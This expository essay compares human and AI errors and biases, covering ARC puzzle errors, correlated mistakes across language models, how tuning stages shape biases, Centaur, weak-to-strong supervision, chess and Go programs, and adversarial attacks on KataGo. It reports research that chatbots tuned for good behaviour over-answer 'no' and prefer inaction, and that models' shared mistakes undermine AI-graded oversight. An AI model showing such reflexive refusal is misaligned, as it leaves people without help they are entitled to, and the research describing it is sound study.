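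In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the rule behind each wrong answer. They took the human errors from attempts by more than 1,700 people, leaving out probable misclicks. The most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so they studied two open-weight reasoning models that still make mistakes, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran the second at three levels of reasoning effort.

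The method starts from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model receives this program and a wrong answer, and proposes changes to a few lines that might produce that answer. A computer then runs each altered program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong answer, allowing for one or two mismatched cells in larger grids. With 15 proposals per wrong answer, the method found matching programs for 49% of people's wrong answers and 52 to 63% of the models'.

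In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues call this attribute misselection, where the solver makes the right kind of change but bases it on the wrong feature. It was the most common type of error for people and for both models.

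People and models also tended to simplify. In another puzzle, the solver has to make four copies of a pattern and rotate each one a quarter turn further than the last. Some people made the four copies without rotating them. To measure this tendency, the researchers compared the length of the program corresponding to each error with that of the correct solution. The method is biased towards shorter programs, so they also ran it on correct answers and subtracted the shortening it produced. After this correction, the programs for people's errors were about 14 percentage points shorter than the correct ones. The figure was about 15 for Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, and 25 for GPT-OSS at low effort.

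The mix of error types was closest to people's for a different setting, GPT-OSS at medium effort:

| Error type | People | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribute | 45.2% | 45.7% |
| Missing steps | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Wrong transformation | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| No recognisable type | 22.3% | 22.8% |

The wrong attribute accounted for 61% of Qwen's errors, so which model looks most human depends on what the researchers measure. The error types are approximate because a language model assigned them. When LeGris and colleagues tested the whole procedure on errors whose type they already knew, it identified the right type about three-quarters of the time at best.

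A program that reproduces an answer is also only a possible explanation of it, and the researchers often found several programs for the same wrong grid. Their method could replace lines in a program but not add any, so it probably missed many errors in which someone made the rule too complicated.

LeGris and colleagues looked for finer differences by training classifiers to tell human errors from model errors. The classifiers used only the number of times each of 160 basic operations had been added to or removed from the correct program. The researchers scored them by AUC, which here is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen model error as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human error on the same puzzle. Three types of classifier scored between 0.65 and 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Models were more likely than people to add arithmetic, such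 as doubling a number, while people were more likely to skip a single step of drawing or recolouring.

People and models often made similar kinds of mistakes, but different puzzles tended to be hard for each. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rate and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34. Presentation may explain part of this difference, since people saw coloured pictures and the models received grids of numbers as text, where a pattern such as symmetry may be harder to notice.

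### Are stronger models more or less like people?

Studdiford and Lupyan found that the most accurate models matched people less. LeGris and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. Two of the model settings they tested were less accurate than people, and their classifiers could tell these from people with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.77. Qwen and GPT-OSS at high effort were more accurate than people, and for them the AUC was only 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than guessing.

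Both results can hold at once, because they measure different things. Studdiford and Lupyan's measure covers all the problems, including those that people get wrong and the model gets right. The classifiers of LeGris and colleagues compare only wrong answers. Suppose a typical person misses 30 of 100 questions:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model misses | 40 | 5 |
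| Of these, questions the person also misses | 25 | 5 |
| Share of the model's errors that the person shares | 63% | 100% |
| Correlation between the model's results and the person's | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The stronger model makes only human mistakes, but its results correlate less with the person's because it avoids most of the person's mistakes. A model that gets 90% of Studdiford and Lupyan's problems right makes only about 43 errors that can be compared with people's. As with a falling kappa, the weaker correlation doesn't show that the model's remaining errors are any less human.

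The classifier result is also less certain than it looks. For a fair comparison, LeGris and colleagues scored the classifiers only on the 56 puzzles where people and every model setting had made at least one error that the method could reproduce. This left 144 human errors and, for the stronger settings, 112 and 128 model errors. The classifiers also had only 197 and 236 errors to learn from for the stronger settings, compared with 714 and 991 for the weaker ones, which alone could make a classifier worse. LeGris and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to accuracy alone, and the margins of error for the stronger settings overlap with those for GPT-OSS at medium effort.

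Looking only at shared failures may also make people and models seem more alike, because puzzles that even the stronger models fail may have one especially tempting wrong rule that leads both to similar answers. On the full set of 400 puzzles, the correlation with people's success rates was about equally weak for all four settings, so there is no sign in those results that stronger models become more human-like.

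A strong model may still find the same questions hard as people do, even if it answers them correctly. Studdiford and Lupyan found some evidence of this in DeepSeek-R1, which wrote longer reasoning on problems that fewer people solved. The pattern held after they controlled for the problem's category and for how strongly another model preferred the right answer.

Difficult sentences show a similar pattern. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of sentence that people tend to misread. One example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the question "Did the man hunt the deer?" The expected answer is no, because the deer is the subject of "ran". People got only 13% of such questions right. They saw the sentence one word at a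 time and couldn't go back, which probably made the task harder for them than for the models.

As models grew larger, their order of difficulty across the seven kinds of sentence tended to become more like people's, and the rank correlation reached 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Each hard sentence also had an easier version with the same meaning or structure. People and models of middling ability did worse on the hard version, while the weakest models did badly on both and the strongest could do well on both. So a model can keep the human order of difficulty even as the gap between hard and easy sentences shrinks toward zero. With only seven kinds of sentence, a few changes in rank alter the correlation a lot. The published scores for GPT-5 with little reasoning imply a correlation of about 0.7.

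*The Shared Word* (2026) found that models were generally more accurate on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers inspected these puzzles and found no single feature that explained its success.

However, the order of difficulty differs considerably between people and models. In a Japanese quiz in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answered one question with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". The relation between human and model difficulty can even reverse on tasks chosen to be easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types of task.

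### Mistakes that models share with one another

If models mainly copied the errors of the people they learned from, a model's errors should be about as similar to people's errors as to other models'. They should be more similar to other models' errors if other parts of the models' design and training matter more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The data were hundreds of older models' published answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

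Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, architecture and size. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

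Some of this agreement may come from the exams rather than from how models think. Exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, so people who answer incorrectly also tend to choose the same wrong option more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of why agreement rises with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions and a good model gives the true answer to all three. If that model is marked wrong on 10 questions, those three are 30% of its supposed errors, and another good model will give the same "wrong" answers. For a model marked wrong on 40 questions, those three can be at most 7.5% of its supposed errors.

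Kim and colleagues didn't compare models with people, so their results can't show whether people also make the errors the models share. LeGris and colleagues compared the two on the ARC puzzles. The models' success rates had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, all higher than any model's correlation with people. Three of the four model settings were the same model at different levels of effort, which probably explains some of the agreement. The models also all read the puzzles as text. Even so, the result resembles what Geirhos and colleagues found in image networks.

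Models' shared weaknesses limit what they can gain from checking one another. A vote among models, like a vote among writers, keeps the errors that most of them make. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A person who is as accurate as the grader but gets different questions wrong would catch more of those mistakes.

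## Experiments that change the training: where human-like behaviour comes from

Models from the same company share more of their mistakes, but they also share training text, methods and design, so comparing finished models can't show which of these is responsible. Nor can it show where human-like biases come from. If one model is more prone to anchoring than another, the cause could be its size, its pretraining text, the people who rated its answers, or chance.

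Researchers can narrow down the cause of human-like behaviour by changing one stage of training and holding the rest fixed. They can test a model before and after that stage, or give different models the same training data. Both approaches need base models or intermediate versions, which commercial developers rarely release, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models.

### Before and after instruction tuning

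Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with versions that had received further training. They tested three biases:

- **The certainty effect** is the extra weight people give to a sure thing. One question offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. Another offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option is worth more on average both times ($800 against $750, and $3,200 against $3,000), but people tend to choose it only in the first question.
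- **The decoy effect** occurs when an option that nobody should want changes the choice between two others. Suppose a shopper is deciding between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one. Adding a third phone that is worse than the expensive one in every respect, but not worse than the cheap one, makes the expensive phone more attractive.
- **Belief bias** is the content effect in which people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

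The score is the share of answers in which a model picks a target option when the biasing element is present, minus the share in the control version. If a model picks the target 90% of the time with the biasing element and 70% without it, the score is 0.20. A positive score means the model's bias runs in the same direction as people's.

| Bias | T5, before → after | Mistral, before → after |
|---|---|---|
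| Certainty effect | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper option | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy favouring the dearer option | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

Belief bias clearly grew in both models. The certainty effect grew too, though the change in T5 was not statistically reliable. The decoy results were mixed. The tuned T5 already chose the more expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly raise that rate.

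The study also included OpenAI's GPT-3, whose certainty score was 0.00 for the base model, 0.24 for a version with instruction tuning and 0.67 for a later version that had also received preference training. Preference training may have strengthened the bias, but OpenAI had not disclosed everything that changed between the versions, so this comparison of finished models can't isolate its effect.

A base model that scores near zero for a bias may still have it. In the decoy test, the GPT-3 base model chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was, so the content of the options could hardly affect its choice. Base models also tended to reply with more questions, so the researchers had to measure them differently, by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers.

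One result suggests that a model can have a bias that is hidden. The researchers showed the base version of Mistral a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, so it could learn the format. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. In this case, instruction tuning may have taught the model how to answer rather than what to prefer. But the other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

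### Swapping the instruction data

If instruction tuning only reveals biases that a base model already has, changing the instruction data should make little difference. Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this by swapping the instruction data.

1. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction datasets that the models' developers had used. OLMo's was Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5's was Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.
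2. They trained each model on each dataset, which makes four combinations.
3. They repeated every combination with three random seeds. A seed sets chance features of training, such as the order of the examples.
4. They scored the resulting 12 models, along with the two original tuned versions, on 32 biases. Each model's scores formed a list of 32 numbers, its bias vector.
5. They grouped the vectors by base model and then by instruction dataset, and checked which grouping put similar vectors together.

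The random seed had a surprisingly large effect. When the researchers trained OLMo on Tulu-2 with three different seeds, its status quo bias was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, although its accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed between 45% and 46%. Researchers who train each model only once could therefore mistake chance variation for an effect of the data. This also weakens the 2023 comparison, which had only one version of each tuned model.

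To compare the groupings, the researchers used measures such as the silhouette score. For each model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its own group and b is the average distance to those in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means the grouping is no help. The average was 0.104 when they grouped by base model, 0.028 when they grouped by instruction dataset and 0.014 for random groups. Six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other teams had tuned showed the same pattern.

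Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining. The base model mattered more than the dataset, but its score of 0.104 is still low. Models built on different base models were only about 12% further apart than models built on the same one. Much of the variation therefore came from other sources, including the seeds.

Belief bias on valid arguments shows the pattern more clearly. These are the averages over three seeds:

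| Base model | After training on Tulu-2 | After training on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Swapping the dataset changed the score by at most 0.03, while swapping the base model changed it by about 0.3. The results for the certainty effect were less clear. The developers' own tuned versions of OLMo and T5 scored −0.13 and 0.17, but the three new runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 averaged zero.

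The opposite signs count against the idea that models inherit their biases from human text. After tuning, T5 accepted valid arguments more often when the conclusion was believable, as people do, while OLMo accepted them less often when it was believable. Both base models had learned from large amounts of human writing, so both scores should be positive if pretraining simply passed on people's belief bias.

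In this experiment, "pretraining" covers every difference between the models that existed before instruction tuning, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text. The swap can therefore show that something about the base model shaped the biases, but not that the text did. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining the same network on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

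Their method of tuning might also have favoured the base model. To save computing power they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 64 means training about 3% as many numbers as in full fine-tuning, and a rank of 512 means 25%. The researchers tried ranks from 64 to 512 and also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Training fewer numbers on fewer examples may leave more of the base model's behaviour in place. The averaged bias scores correlated with those of the developers' own tuned versions at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The Llama 2 and Mistral models had received full fine-tuning, which makes LoRA a less likely explanation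 for the overall pattern, but none of the models in the study had more than 11 billion parameters.

### A bias that appears after fine-tuning

Research on omission bias in moral dilemmas suggests the opposite. The fourth study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the chatbot strongly preferred inaction and tended to answer "no", while the base model and Centaur did neither.

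Centaur had also been fine-tuned but did not show the biases, so fine-tuning alone isn't enough to produce them. They seem to come from something about training a model to be a good chatbot. Maier told Dolan that they came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. The "no" bias fits this account well, because it is hard to see how a model could have copied it from people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" wordings, while the four chatbots' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

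The evidence covers only one family of models, and the base model's result has the usual ambiguity of a score near zero.

The swap experiment and the Llama comparison can both be right, partly because they answer different questions. Suppose any instruction dataset adds 0.3 to a model's bias score:

| | Before tuning | After dataset X | After dataset Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
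| Model B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A before-and-after comparison shows that tuning raised the bias in both models. A swap shows that the choice of dataset made no difference and that the whole gap between A and B comes from the base model. The 2023 and 2025 results on belief bias could be compatible for a similar reason, if tuning brings out a tendency whose direction depends on the base model.

Raters are also more likely to influence some biases than others. People judge moral advice when they compare a chatbot's answers, and they may slightly prefer cautious advice, which optimisation could then magnify. Few raters would notice that an irrelevant number had shifted a budget estimate. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in these studies measured what the raters rewarded.

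Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found a similar division within a single model. They asked Olmo 3 7B for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and counted it as biased if more than 65% of its answers were the same. They then placed each question in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called the bias deep if the most common answer mostly stayed the same, and shallow otherwise. "Monarch" was a deep bias, while 42 was a shallow one, because the model gave it in response to 73% of direct requests for a random number but only 13% of the reworded ones.

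The base model had deep biases, which held up across situations, on 9.8% of 4,442 questions, and shallow biases, which depended on the wording, on 8.0%. After instruction tuning, the figures were 10.8% and 25.0%. By the end of training, after preference training and training with checkable rewards, they were 12.6% and 38.9%. So pretraining set most of the deep biases, and every later stage added shallow ones.

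No choice of butterfly is wrong, so these are not cognitive biases in the psychologists' sense, and the study had no human comparison. But the study suggests a test for the other experiments. If the omission and "no" biases are shallow, rewording the dilemmas should weaken them. Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas in one study and used everyday ones from Reddit in another, and the chatbots showed both biases each time, so later training can evidently create a bias that isn't tied to one phrasing.

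### Preference training on its own

The 2025 swap involved no preference training, and Llama's chatbot version had received both instruction tuning and preference training. To separate the effects of these two stages, researchers need a copy of the model saved between them, which the Olmo developers provide.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used these copies to find where one preference begins. In the test, a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request, one harmless and one harmful. The text stops just before the user reports the result. An unbiased model should give heads and tails equal probability. Nguyen measured how much more probability the model gave to the result that led to the harmless task, averaged over 400 versions that varied the tasks, their order and which side of the coin was assigned to each task.

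In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, this bias was almost absent in the base model and after instruction tuning, then jumped after preference training. The Think version, a reasoning model, went through the same sequence of stages but never developed the bias. Instruct's preference data ranked chat responses, while Think's contrasted a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's. Nguyen infers that the bias depends on the content of the comparisons, not on preference training as such. The two models' instruction data may also have differed, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

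A person who expected a coin to land on the side they preferred would be guilty of wishful thinking, but Nguyen didn't test people. Other stage-by-stage results show that preference training often changes little:

- *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) gave OLMo 2 1B a test in which 0.5 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. The score was 0.591 after instruction tuning, 0.599 after preference training and about 0.594 after training on checkable rewards.
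- *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that Olmo 3 barely reacted to fabricated statistics when it judged sources. Its score for telling them apart was 0.02 after both instruction tuning and preference training, and 0.06 at the end. Over the same stages, its score for spotting incoherent descriptions of research methods went from 0.44 to 0.39 and then to 0.61.

None of these experiments tested anchoring, framing or the certainty effect immediately before and after preference training. Horter and colleagues argue that raters' cognitive biases become part of the reward model, giving the example of doctors, who are prone to anchoring. But their experiment used simulated raters, so the best evidence from real training is still the comparison of two GPT-3 versions, which may have differed in other ways. At least one bias may arise without human feedback. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language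 Models* reports preliminary evidence that base models can favour an option because it did well relative to its alternatives, even when another option pays more.

### Training a model on people's choices

If pretraining leaves a model only partly human-like, researchers can try to make it more so by fine-tuning it on human behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a text dataset of more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The model learned to predict a participant's next choice from a transcript of the session so far, including their earlier choices.

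In the version that *Nature* published in 2025, the team tested Centaur on participants it had not learned from. Its average penalty, the same −log p used in pretraining, was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the choice a person made. Llama without the fine-tuning had a penalty of 0.58 (about 56%), and the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks had 0.56 (about 57%).

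Fine-tuning on psychology data clearly improved the predictions, but Llama was almost as good as the specialised models before it. Much of the ability to predict people's choices must therefore come from ordinary pretraining, or from patterns in the transcript that any good predictor could pick up, such as a participant who keeps pressing the same button.

Most of Centaur's critics accept that it predicts behaviour well but dispute what this shows about cognition. Pirolli (2025) writes in *Not Even Wrong* that the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim that the *Nature* version toned down. Pirolli argues that Centaur leads instead to "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether a model that reproduces people's behaviour must share their mental processes. As with Quicksort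 and Mergesort, two systems can produce the same outputs by different steps.

Another criticism is that Centaur doesn't always behave like a person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Fine-tuning on human choices had made the model better at predicting people's behaviour in the kinds of experiment it was trained on, but hadn't given it human memory limits.

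Later training can also make a model worse at predicting people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with versions that had received post-training, typically instruction tuning and preference training. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as whether to accept an offer in a negotiation. The researchers correlated the probability each model gave to "accept" with what people did.

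The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the tuned version did better in 57 of 71 pairs for games with only one round, and in 62 of 90 for choices between simple lotteries. The same reversal occurred within the bargaining game, where tuned models did better in 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round, but base models did better in 82 of 86 after that.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart explain this by the difference between what people approve of and what they do. In games with several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and raters don't usually reward this behaviour. In single-round games, people stay closer to the textbook solution, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The tuned models' predictions were also closer to that solution than the base models'. If tuning had simply damaged the models,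 they should have got worse at predicting every kind of game.

The counts show how often each type of model won, but not by how much. In the games with several rounds, the participants also played against language models, usually without being told, so people might behave differently with one another. A model can also predict a grudge without holding one, as Yudkowsky's actress illustrates, and a base model can represent human-like choices without making them when it answers as an assistant. So it appears that a model can predict human-like choices without being specifically trained to, and that training it to be helpful can remove some of them.

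### Learning from a weaker teacher

In all these experiments, nobody knows exactly which errors the human-made data contained. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a small model as the teacher, because they can compare every label it produces with the right answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used the small model as a stand-in for people, because they wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves.

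A small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, mistakes included. A larger model learned from those labels alone. The researchers measured how much of the gap in ability it recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

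When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, the share recovered was typically about half on standard language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Students gained least over their teachers as reward models, which predict which answer people will prefer, usually recovering only about 10%.

The students did copy some of their teachers' errors. If a student agrees with its teacher more often than the teacher is right, they must share some mistakes, and Burns and colleagues often found this. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorise them. A weak teacher's labels seem to work partly by showing a strong model which task to do, which the model then does using abilities it already has.

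A strong model may be more likely to copy human errors than a small model's errors. GPT-4's training data probably contained few examples of the mistakes a GPT-2-sized model makes, but any model trained on the web has been trained on many examples of human mistakes. Burns and colleagues raised this concern themselves, and Krestnikov's later finding that models resist random errors better than errors that follow a rule gives it some support.

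Later research linked the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for an idealised problem of predicting numbers that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

with all three measured as average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The proof assumes that the student already has a good internal representation of the task. Goel and colleagues (2025) found a matching pattern in real language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*: students gained more from teachers whose mistakes were less like their own. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, which would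 leave a student with less to gain from a teacher that is itself a model.

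## Chess and Go: systems trained with and without human examples

The cleanest way to find out what human examples contribute is to train the same network once with them and once without. This is possible for board games but not for language, because a model can't learn English without text that people wrote. A game-playing program can learn from records of human games or by playing against itself, and in both cases the rules determine the winner. Strong programs can score every move, and online records show which moves players at each skill level chose.

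### The same network with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of its network on human games.

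The network takes in a position and produces a probability pₐ for each move a and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Apart from a small term that keeps its internal numbers from growing too large, the penalty is

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

where z is the actual result and πₐ is the target probability for move a. When the network learns from human games, π is 1 for the move the person played and 0 for every other move. The second term is then −log p, the same penalty as in pretraining.

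In self-play, the targets come from a search. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, more of them for moves that look promising. If 1,200 begin with one move and 400 with another, the targets for those moves are 0.75 and 0.25. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network improves by learning to predict the search's results, which in turn improves the next search.

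AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Silver and colleagues then tested both networks on professional games:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training. The second row is a less fair comparison, because the researchers gave errors in predicting the winner only a hundredth of the weight when they trained on human games.

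AlphaGo Zero's network never saw a human game, yet it predicted almost half of professionals' moves. Training a network on human games raised that share by only about 5 percentage points. A larger self-trained network reached 51.3% after 40 days. Much of the resemblance must therefore come from the game, since two strong players will often find the same good move. These results only partly support Silver and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

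AlphaGo Zero learned in a less human order. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. But it was slow to learn ladders, which are among the first things human beginners learn. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board.

### Predicting human moves and mistakes

Professionals mostly play good moves, so researchers need weaker players' games to study whether a program makes human mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used games from the chess site Lichess, where the average rating was 1525. They trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict a person's next move. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a different 100-point rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900.

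The researchers compared Maia with two strong chess programs, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish combined search with rules written by human experts for judging positions. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go.

| Program | Human moves matched, at best | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
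| Leela, early version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Making a strong program weaker didn't make it play more like a human. Chess sites often weaken Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it searches, but its strongest versions predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than its weaker versions did. The early version of Leela played poorly, but it matched weak human players less closely than any other program in the table, so a program can evidently play at a beginner's level while making different mistakes.

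Training on human games doesn't fully explain Maia's lead over Leela. Maia also chooses a move without searching and takes into account the last six moves by each player. Adding even a short search made it match human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less often, a drop about as large as its lead. Comparing the nine Maia networks gives better evidence of the human games' effect, because the networks differed only in whose games they learned from. Each was most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on.

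Maia also predicted blunders (large mistakes) better than Leela did, although every program predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. This is partly unavoidable because players make different mistakes. If 45 of 100 players find the best move and the other 55 split evenly among 11 mistakes, a program that predicts one move for all of them can match at most 45. But Maia's advantage on blunders shows that players share some of them and that a network can learn these from examples. *Maia-2* (2024), which uses one network for all ratings, reports a further improvement that was larger for mistakes than for the best moves.

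The latest version, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of moves on a different test set, according to *Chessformer* (2026). In a separate test reported in *Matilda* (2026), it matched 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% by those rated 2500 to 2800. Weaker players are harder to predict, as we would expect if many of their errors are independent slips.

Other errors depend on things the board doesn't show. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that also receives the players' clock times. It matched people's moves 1.3 percentage points more often than Maia-3 overall, and 4.9 points more often when the player had almost no time left. Maia-3 wasn't trained on such positions, but scrambling the clock times removed most of the new network's advantage, so the network was using the clock times.

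Maia also picks up some known human biases. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia, like people, favoured captures and checks more than Leela did, but it did not show people's reluctance to move pieces backward.

A network that predicts people's moves well may still not play like them. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, reports that Maia-3 plays too strongly when set to a low rating. Marcus makes a competing program, but the complaint is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a network choosing the most likely moves can outplay the people it learned from.

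### A blind spot that self-play left

A program trained by self-play can still have blind spots, so not all blind spots are inherited from people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play and plays far better than any person. They trained an opponent only to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

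The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo misjudged whether the ring was safe. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before it lost the stones.

Searching further ahead helped only a little. When KataGo explored 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of games.

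A person can use the same method without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win. Other people have since beaten several other Go programs with this method.

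KataGo's developers added examples of these positions to its training, which stopped the original attack. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents that beat the improved versions, mostly with larger or differently shaped rings. They then trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new opponent still beat the resulting version in 81% of games, using less than 5% of its computing power. To a person, these variations of the ring look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

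Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a different type of network and it had the same weakness, so the type of network isn't the cause either. They consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. A program that only plays copies of itself may rarely meet a position that would expose its mistake, since its opponent misjudges the position too. Testing this would require training the same network on human games and attacking it in the same way, which neither study did. Human games might not help, since they may also contain few of these rings.

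KataGo was trained without text or human raters. Systems other than language models can therefore acquire blind spots that people don't have, and can keep them after becoming far stronger than any person.

### Language models that learned chess from text

General-purpose language models learn chess from game records and from what people write about the game, and their play partly reflects this. The Spectator reported that at a 2025 exhibition tournament between language models, almost every game opened with the Sicilian defence, presumably because people write about it so much. We would also expect these models to make beginners' mistakes, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, but they also attempt illegal moves.

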